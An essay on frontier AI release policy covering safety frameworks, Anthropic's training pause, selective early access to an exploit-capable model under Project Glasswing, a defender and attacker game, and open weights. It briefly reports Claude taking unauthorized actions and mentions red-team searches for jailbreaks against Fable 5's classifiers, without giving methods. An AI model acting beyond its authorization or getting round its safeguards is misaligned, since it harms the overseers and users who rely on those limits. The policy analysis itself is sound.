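OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new structure was more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. This gap is serious in practice because two people can agree that a model has crossed the Critical threshold and needs strong filters,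 yet disagree about whether filters that fail once in a thousand attempts are good enough.

### Why a careful company can still choose badly

Better wording would not remove a more basic problem. Even if a company tests thoroughly and estimates the danger correctly, its own gains and losses differ from the public's. A simple model shows how much this matters. (The letters B and s have new meanings here.)

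The company releases the model if B > s·p·L.

The public as a whole, including the company, is better off only if B + G > p·L.

B is the company's gain from the release and G is the benefit to everyone else. L is the total loss if serious harm occurs, p is the probability of that harm, and s is the share of the loss the company expects to bear. That share is small for a very large disaster, if only because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

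| Invented figures | Company bears 2% of the loss | Company bears all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain, B | $1bn | $1bn |
| Benefit to others, G | $2bn | $2bn |
| Total loss if harm occurs, L | $500bn | $500bn |
| Chance of harm, p | 1% | 0.4% |
| Company's expected cost, s·p·L | $0.1bn | $2bn |
| What the company does | Releases | Withholds |
| Expected loss to everyone, p·L | $5bn | $2bn |
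| Benefit to everyone, B + G | $3bn | $3bn |
| Better choice for the public | Withhold | Release |

A company that bears 2 per cent of the loss releases the model, because it stands to gain $1 billion for an expected cost of $100 million. The release costs society $2 billion on average, because the public's expected loss of $5 billion exceeds the total benefit of $3 billion. If the company instead bears the whole loss and the chance of harm is 0.4 per cent, it withholds a model that would have left society $1 billion better off on average.

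Solving each inequality for p gives the chance of harm below which a release is acceptable to each party. The public should accept a release if the chance is below (B + G)/L, which is 0.6 per cent. A company that bears 2 per cent of the loss will release at any chance below B/(s·L), which is 10 per cent, while a company that bears all of the loss will release only below 0.2 per cent. With these figures, the company would make the right choice whatever the chance of harm if it bore exactly a third of the loss, because it collects a third of the benefit. Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes therefore makes it too cautious if other people receive most of the benefit.

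Real decisions are harder because nobody knows p. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, the true chance of harm is 1 per cent, and all five sincerely apply the public's limit of 0.6 per cent. Their tests give estimates of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 per cent. These average 1 per cent, and four companies hold back, but the company with the 0.3 per cent estimate releases its model. The more companies there are at the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the risk.

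The model also leaves out conscience and reputation. A chief executive who cares about the victims will act as though s were larger. Amodei argues that companies can also benefit from caution through their reputations, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates notice and companies can afford, though the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. It is less effective when caution means giving up a large part of B.

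### When others are releasing too

Anthropic defends its weaker promises by arguing that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one company stops to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted in its policy that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

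The release inequality can take account of this difficulty. Suppose a rival has already released an equal model, so a second release would raise the chance of harm by only 0.2 percentage points, adding $1 billion in expected loss. The second release would also add little of the $3 billion benefit in the earlier example, because customers and researchers can already use the rival's model. If it would bring its maker $500 million and everyone else $200 million, the public would still lose overall. A company that counts only the risk its own release adds must count only the added benefit too. Anthropic's policy requires an account of the benefits when the company relies on this kind of argument, whereas OpenAI's clause about rivals covers only the risk.

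Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, assumes that some releases will go wrong whatever the companies do. Safety frameworks deal almost entirely with prevention, through tests, conditions for release and limits on use. Mengesha argues that AI laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments do not know how the others would respond if prevention failed, and would have to work it out during the crisis. One example is a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biological laboratories. Companies sort dangers into separate categories such as cyber and biology, so it is unclear whose plan would apply.

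Mengesha attributes the neglect of emergency planning to the same mismatch between private and public interests. A company pays for the planning, but the benefits spread to everyone. Managers also dislike writing down exactly what would make them act, because vagueness leaves them freer to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a set of crisis scenarios, and every relevant organisation would file a plan for each, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test them in exercises. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power. They might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if the conditions they had set for acting were met and they did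 nothing.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no new data. It draws on arrangements for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, where the warning signs are easier to define. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a full registry might give everyone false confidence. But a basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It could save days at the start in the earlier hospital example, because the hospitals would already know whom the developer would call and what to do first.

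Mengesha also says that company frameworks include firm commitments to halt or withhold a model when safeguards are missing, and cites Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic has since weakened that commitment, so prevention is less certain than Mengesha assumes and the case for emergency planning is stronger.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its makers intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

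Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) puts this step first. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". In September, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) had reported an earlier interruption that did follow an incident. Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

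Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

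| Measure | Forecast by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before research use, kept up throughout | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait before research use | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a legal minimum | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

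Lifland estimates that postponing the pretraining run by six weeks causes an overall delay of only two or three days, because other work continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, then use those improvements in the postponed run. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the postponement. Both sets of forecasts come from that same model, so neither confirms the other.

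The delay can be useful even if it makes dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Amodei's stated aim was to have better security and alignment by then, and six weeks of work on those could matter more than the three extra days. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether it did. The pause on general release matters more directly to people exposed to misuse, but only until another company offers similar capabilities.

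The announcement does not seem to have frightened investors. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have contributed, but there is little sign that shareholders expected caution to cost them much.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One commenter asked whether the delay was genuine, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would expose a sham.

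In September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, first called for a slowdown, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised the broader question of whether the industry should police itself at all. It also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei does not claim that self-regulation is enough either. The November essay proposes that government should be able to block both releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Until government has that power, Amodei can end the pause at his own discretion, just as he began it.

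### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can expose a sham pause or a test result managers ignored only if they can speak safely. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, so managers cannot easily restrict its contents to a small group.

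OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether this kind of check works. The Associated Press reported both accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

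The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

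A company with dangerous technology needs confidentiality rules, and safety researchers can break them like anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty, all in a case where METR was evaluating its models. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them which results deserve a closer look. If Korbak's account is right, employees can lose their jobs over how they handle those conversations, even when having them is part of their work.

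## Giving defenders access before everyone else

Company safety frameworks mostly cover whether to release a model and offer much less guidance on who should get it first. In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide both for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could start fixing flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

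### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It named eleven partners: seven large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

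The company did this because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon.

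Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. The main exercise in its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-protected company. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version AISI tested a month later finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, which no model had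 completed before, in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with an error range of 3 to 13 months. Its advance in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above the 2025 level in May, but those organisations had just received a great deal of free computing to look for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it.

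If Epoch is right, much of the benefit of giving defenders Mythos Preview first came from keeping it away from attackers, who need exploits. Defenders could have done a good part of the searching with models already on the market. Mythos Preview mainly gave them fewer false alarms, because it could confirm that a flaw was real by writing a working exploit.

Mozilla had the best-documented success. Version 150 of its Firefox browser, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for version 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An attacker usually needs more than one high-rated flaw to take over a user's computer, because Firefox has several layers of protection. No team of humans would have found so many flaws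 so fast, although The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every one.

Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla's engineers had been preparing since February, when they started building a system in which a model looks for a flaw in a given file, writes a test to prove the flaw exists, and passes the result on for sorting and repair. They built it around Opus 4.6 and switched to the stronger model when they got access.

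### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Few of the people who received Mythos Preview's findings had a staff like Mozilla's. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and sent what it found to their maintainers. It publishes running totals on a page last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures.

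| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

So maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws by November, and the backlog had tripled. The count of 629 patched flaws overstates the protection in one respect, because it includes every flaw for which the project has produced a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. The count may also be too low, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

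In a May update also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but it gave no overall count of how many the partners had fixed. For open-source software, it counted 75 patches for 530 serious flaws. It said the number was low because it was still early in the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw, its count missed some patches, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

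The first reason no longer applies to the flaws reported by May. By 2 November, the software's maintainers had known about them for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, three in five would still have been open. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates. Overload is the most likely explanation for most of the flaws still open. Companies repairing their own code worked much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

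The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Later checks address part of his concern. By November, outside security firms had confirmed as real 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they checked, although Anthropic had hired the firms. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that outsiders can later confirm that it has not rewritten the details. Until it releases the details, the public can see severity ratings for the reported flaws but cannot check them.

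### From restricted model to public version

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released one to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, only a handful of organisations had access to such a model. The release came 63 days after the April announcement.

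Anthropic released the new model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, and the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards on cyber work. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and they flagged requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

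Defenders kept their head start after 9 June only if the classifiers withstood attempts to bypass them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks ruling out such methods is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch the people using them.

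### The release as a race

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker to work out how long the defender's head start should be. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker has only the previous one until the window closes. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also keep the model from both, which Landolt and colleagues call an embargo.

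The defender and attacker then race over each flaw, each attempting one step a week. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. A shipped patch also gives the attacker a shortcut, because comparing the old program with the new one shows where the flaw was. Each step has a fixed chance of success that depends on the model in use.

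| Chance of success in one week | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a chance p of succeeding each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Shipping always takes one week. If both sides have Mythos Preview:

attacker ready = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

patch ships = 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

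An attacker left with Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks, so the defender finishes first. The same sums for the laboratory's three choices give this comparison:

| Laboratory's choice | Attacker ready | Patch ships | Who is ahead, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Public release (both have Mythos Preview) | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
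| Head start (only the defender has Mythos Preview) | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

A public release makes both sides faster but doubles the attacker's lead, because Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. These figures are averages, and an individual attacker can be faster. Even with Opus 4.6, an attacker has a 3 per cent chance (0.22 × 0.14) of succeeding at both steps on the first try and having a working exploit after two weeks.

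Shipping a patch protects only the people who install it. Landolt and colleagues take the average time to remediate a flaw in the software sector, about 63 days, and assume that installation rises steadily until everyone has the patch nine weeks after it ships. The damage from an attack in any week is then

damage = d × (1 − share of machines patched)

where d is the damage with no machines patched. In the head-start case the attacker is ready a week and a half after the patch ships, when only about 17 per cent of machines have it. Winning the race by that margin therefore reduces the damage without preventing most of it.

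The laboratory weighs the defender's welfare against a fixed penalty for each week it withholds the model from the attacker. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks if the defender has two flaws to repair, and about 12 weeks if there is only one. With two flaws, the 24-week head start reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a public release to 0.27, or by about a fifth. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated probabilities at random within their margins of error, some head start was the best choice in 95 per cent of 150 trials.

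They also calculate a frequency of 0.27 for a world in which both sides have GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On these figures, a six-month head start for defenders roughly offsets the increase in attacks that newer models brought.

### Where the race differs from the real one

The weekly chances of success are guesses made by a language model. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate each rate from test results. The five sets of estimates differed only moderately, but they may share the same mistakes because one model produced them all. Random variation around the estimates would not reveal those mistakes.

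The game also includes at most three flaws, because the calculation grows too large with more, while maintainers in 2026 had thousands. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview who already knows about a flaw ships the patch after an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 6.9 weeks. In the open-source projects, most of the flaws reported by May were still unpatched after 23 weeks. A better model is enough to speed up the defender in the game, but the volunteers needed more time to work on repairs. A longer early-access window would help them little unless somebody also paid for that work.

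A smaller problem is that the game may make users look about twice as quick to install patches as the 63-day average behind it implies. If installation rises steadily and is complete after nine weeks (63 days), the average machine gets the patch after four and a half weeks. For the average to be 63 days, it would have to take 18 weeks for everyone to install it.

A more serious problem is that the game has only one laboratory, which decides how long attackers wait. If a rival offered everyone an equal model in week 8, the window would end then. A 24-week window starting on 7 April 2026 would have lasted until 22 September, but by August Z.ai already had a model that outscored Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws.

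The laboratory in the game also gives more weight to other people's gains than most companies do. It counts everything the defenders gain as its own, which comes to 3.48 units over the 24-week window, and it loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 in all. A company that counted only 2 per cent of other people's gain, like the one in the earlier example, would put the benefit at 0.07 and release the model much sooner. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory may choose a shorter window than the public would want, and they leave the remedy to future work.

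None of this reverses the ranking of the three policies. The attacker has fewer steps to complete, so a new tool for both sides tends to help the attacker sooner, and this result does not depend on the exact rates. The 168-day figure, however, rests on an invented value for the harm caused by delay, so it should not be used as a rule.

### Choosing who goes first

Landolt treats the defender as a single player, but in practice a developer has to choose defenders from thousands of candidates. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) criticized developers for making these choices ad hoc and without explanation. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to restrict a dangerous model to trusted parties but did not define "trusted party".

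They propose that companies publish "responsible access policies" with at least three parts. The company would test what the model can do under each form of access, since a user who can retrain a model may get much more out of it than one with a chat window. It would assess each group of users by skill, resources and likely purpose. And it would commit in advance to the conditions under which a group gains or loses access. Kembery and Reed suggest setting the results out in a matrix of user groups and forms of access. Anthropic's arrangement of June 2026 fits into one easily:

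| Group | Cyber requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| General public (Fable 5) | Opus 4.8 answers those the classifiers catch | Opus 4.8 answers most |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | The full model answers | As for the public |
| Selected biology researchers (planned) | As for the public | The full model answers |

A responsible access policy would also have to justify each cell. A small firm that writes software for regional hospitals and applies to join the second row, for example, would need to know what evidence of good security it must show, who decides, how long that takes and what would end its access later. Anthropic published some of this information over time. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, on condition that each met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The trade magazine IDM reported that providers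 of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and safety testers would have priority. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals on any paid plan have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October, and the Glasswing partners have moved into one of those levels.

An application process is fairer than a list of partners that the company drew up in private, but under this proposal the company still controls the process. Kembery and Reed ask for clear definitions so that outsiders can notice when a company breaks its policy, but they give nobody the power to correct the breach. They also warn that a badly applied policy could weaken the demand for legislation without making access any more responsible. Their paper came out 17 months before Mythos Preview and has no cases to test the idea on.

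Too much caution also has drawbacks. Kembery and Reed list slower safety research, lost uses and more power for those who already have it. Biologists faced some of these drawbacks in June, when Fable 5 began routing most of their questions to a weaker model.

### Objections to selective access

Private companies now decide who gets the best protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI ran a similar scheme that let security researchers it had vetted use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Applicants whom either company turned down could not appeal to a public body.

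Supporters can reply that early access also benefits people who don't receive it. Everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes, and a repair to Linux also protects hospitals outside Glasswing. This is a good argument for giving access first to the makers of widely used software. It is weaker for mistakes that other organisations make in their own systems. The NCSC found that the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly exploited things like forgotten access keys, which no fix to Firefox or Linux removes. An organisation has to look for these in its own systems, and for that it needs a capable model, or at least someone to run a search on its behalf.

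Anthropic accounted for the programme to some extent. It had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. But the report was not addressed to anyone in particular, and no outside body had the job of questioning or changing the choice of partners. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might be best placed to run this work in the medium term, but it was still running the selection itself when it introduced the three levels of access in October.

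The first choices favoured large organisations, and all eleven named partners have their headquarters in the United States. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026), but still left out most of the world. Small firms also had difficulty meeting the security requirements and paying once the free credits ran out. Anthropic more than halved the price with Mythos 5, and in August it offered open-source developers another $35 million in credits, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. The maintainers were short of time, however, so credits for using Claude help only as far as the model can take over the checking and patching.

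Governments can also block access to models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic cut off all customers to ensure compliance, and later restored both models. The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. In a statement quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*, Anthropic said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find flaws. Anyone who relies on a restricted model for repairs depends on both the developer and its government for access.

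Selective access also makes money. Axios observed that it lets the two companies sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both were considering going public. Several Glasswing partners sell security products and compete with firms that had to wait. Anthropic can point to the $100 million in free use, but free use is also a common way to win customers. This conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else choose who gets early access, particularly among security vendors, whose case for going first is less obvious. It does not prove that Anthropic chose badly, and makers of operating systems and browsers would be near the top of any sensible list.

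Finally, the risk of a leak grows with each additional recipient. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during the head start. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. With 200 it is 87 per cent. Wider access is fairer and gets more software repaired, but it also makes the head start more likely to end early.

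Such a leak would be easier to contain than a leak of the weights, because Mythos runs on servers where Anthropic can block an account. Since June, Anthropic has stored records of all Mythos-class model use for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. But blocking an account would not stop someone from stealing the findings. In November, more than 4,000 reported open-source flaws had no known patch. Anthropic leaves the project's name and the type of flaw out of its public ledger until the repair deadline passes. The maintainers have the full reports, however, so a thief who broke into their email could learn about the flaws without using the model.

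## Open weights and releases that cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic can cut off a careless Mythos customer, but a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to cut off users. It also can't see how people use the model or correct the copies they have downloaded.

A developer might learn, a month after release, that its model gives dangerously detailed advice on sabotaging a water supply. If the developer hosts the model, it can add a filter the same afternoon and search its records for anyone who asked. If it has published the weights, it can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that nobody can make users install the correction, and that people who want the dangerous advice have a reason not to. Ordinary open-source software has less of this problem.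 The people who need to install a Firefox security fix, for example, are the ones the flaw put at risk, whereas an attacker misusing a model would have to install the fix that stops the attack.

Accidental misuse also becomes harder to notice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that further training on harmless data can unintentionally erode a model's safeguards. (They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and for Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3.) A clinic that adapts an open model to its own records might weaken the model's medical warnings this way, and the developer would never find out.

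Because of these losses, a court or regulator that examines the decision afterwards can still punish the company but cannot order it to undo the release. Any check meant to prevent harm therefore has to come before publication. Testers also have to consider whatever other people could turn the model into, whereas testers of a hosted model can examine the system as the company runs it. Few people have the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but one team that does can post the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible for harm from such altered versions.

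### The least cautious developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate what happens when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all of them want only the common good, the one who most overestimates the benefit will act, and the others cannot prevent it by holding back.

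If N developers each have an independent chance p of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. This calculation does not assume that any developer is greedy or careless. Real companies also earn money and attention from a release, which makes each of them more likely to go ahead.

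The assumption of independence matters a great deal. The table keeps five developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, and changes only how they reach their decisions.

| How the five developers decide | Chance of a mistaken release |
|---|---|
| Each judges alone | 41% |
| They share one test for half of all models and judge the rest alone | 25% |
| All rely on one shared test, or all copy whoever decides first | 10% |
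| They take a majority vote and obey it | 0.9% |
| They pool their evidence and obey the average estimate | 0.2% |

A shared test lowers the figure because the developers are now wrong together or not at all, although when the test is wrong all five release. Imitation helps only if companies copy restraint as well as release. If they copy releases alone, the chance of at least one mistake stays at 41 per cent, and more companies then follow the first. Pooling does best because individual errors partly cancel out. (The last row assumes that the errors are of similar size and follow a bell curve.)

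Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone hold back from doing so. They can vote, defer to an existing institution or, if they cannot communicate, require stronger evidence before acting as the number of possible actors grows. One objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might have gone the other way if it had included outsiders. A vote among AI developers would also exclude outsiders, who make up most of the people a bad release could harm.

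Only an international institution could bind every developer, because under national laws a model can still be released from whichever country is most willing to allow it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American rule against publishing weights would leave them online. The Chinese government insists on both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

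### For and against publishing

The dispute intensified in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open model nearly as capable as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, and that Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. It argues that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because outsiders cannot see the models' faults and everyone depends on the same few companies.

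There is good evidence that outside scrutiny is useful. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement by the American developer Thinking Machines, points out that researchers learned how shallow a model's refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Openness also spreads power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, defends open models as a tool for activists under authoritarian governments, who can hardly rely on a service that a company or a state can switch off.

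Defenders have a similar reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw. The US export order in June cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to find security flaws. A hospital running an open model on its own machines would have kept its access, and its patients' records would have stayed on site.

Seger and colleagues accept many of these benefits but argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to open, "at least initially". They think developers can provide much of the same value in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers deep access to a closed model. This answers the argument about scrutiny fairly well, as long as someone other than the developer chooses the researchers. The argument about power still stands, because the developer can shut everyone out.

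In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban on open models and called harmless ones a public good, but disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worried mainly about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would work only if China took part.

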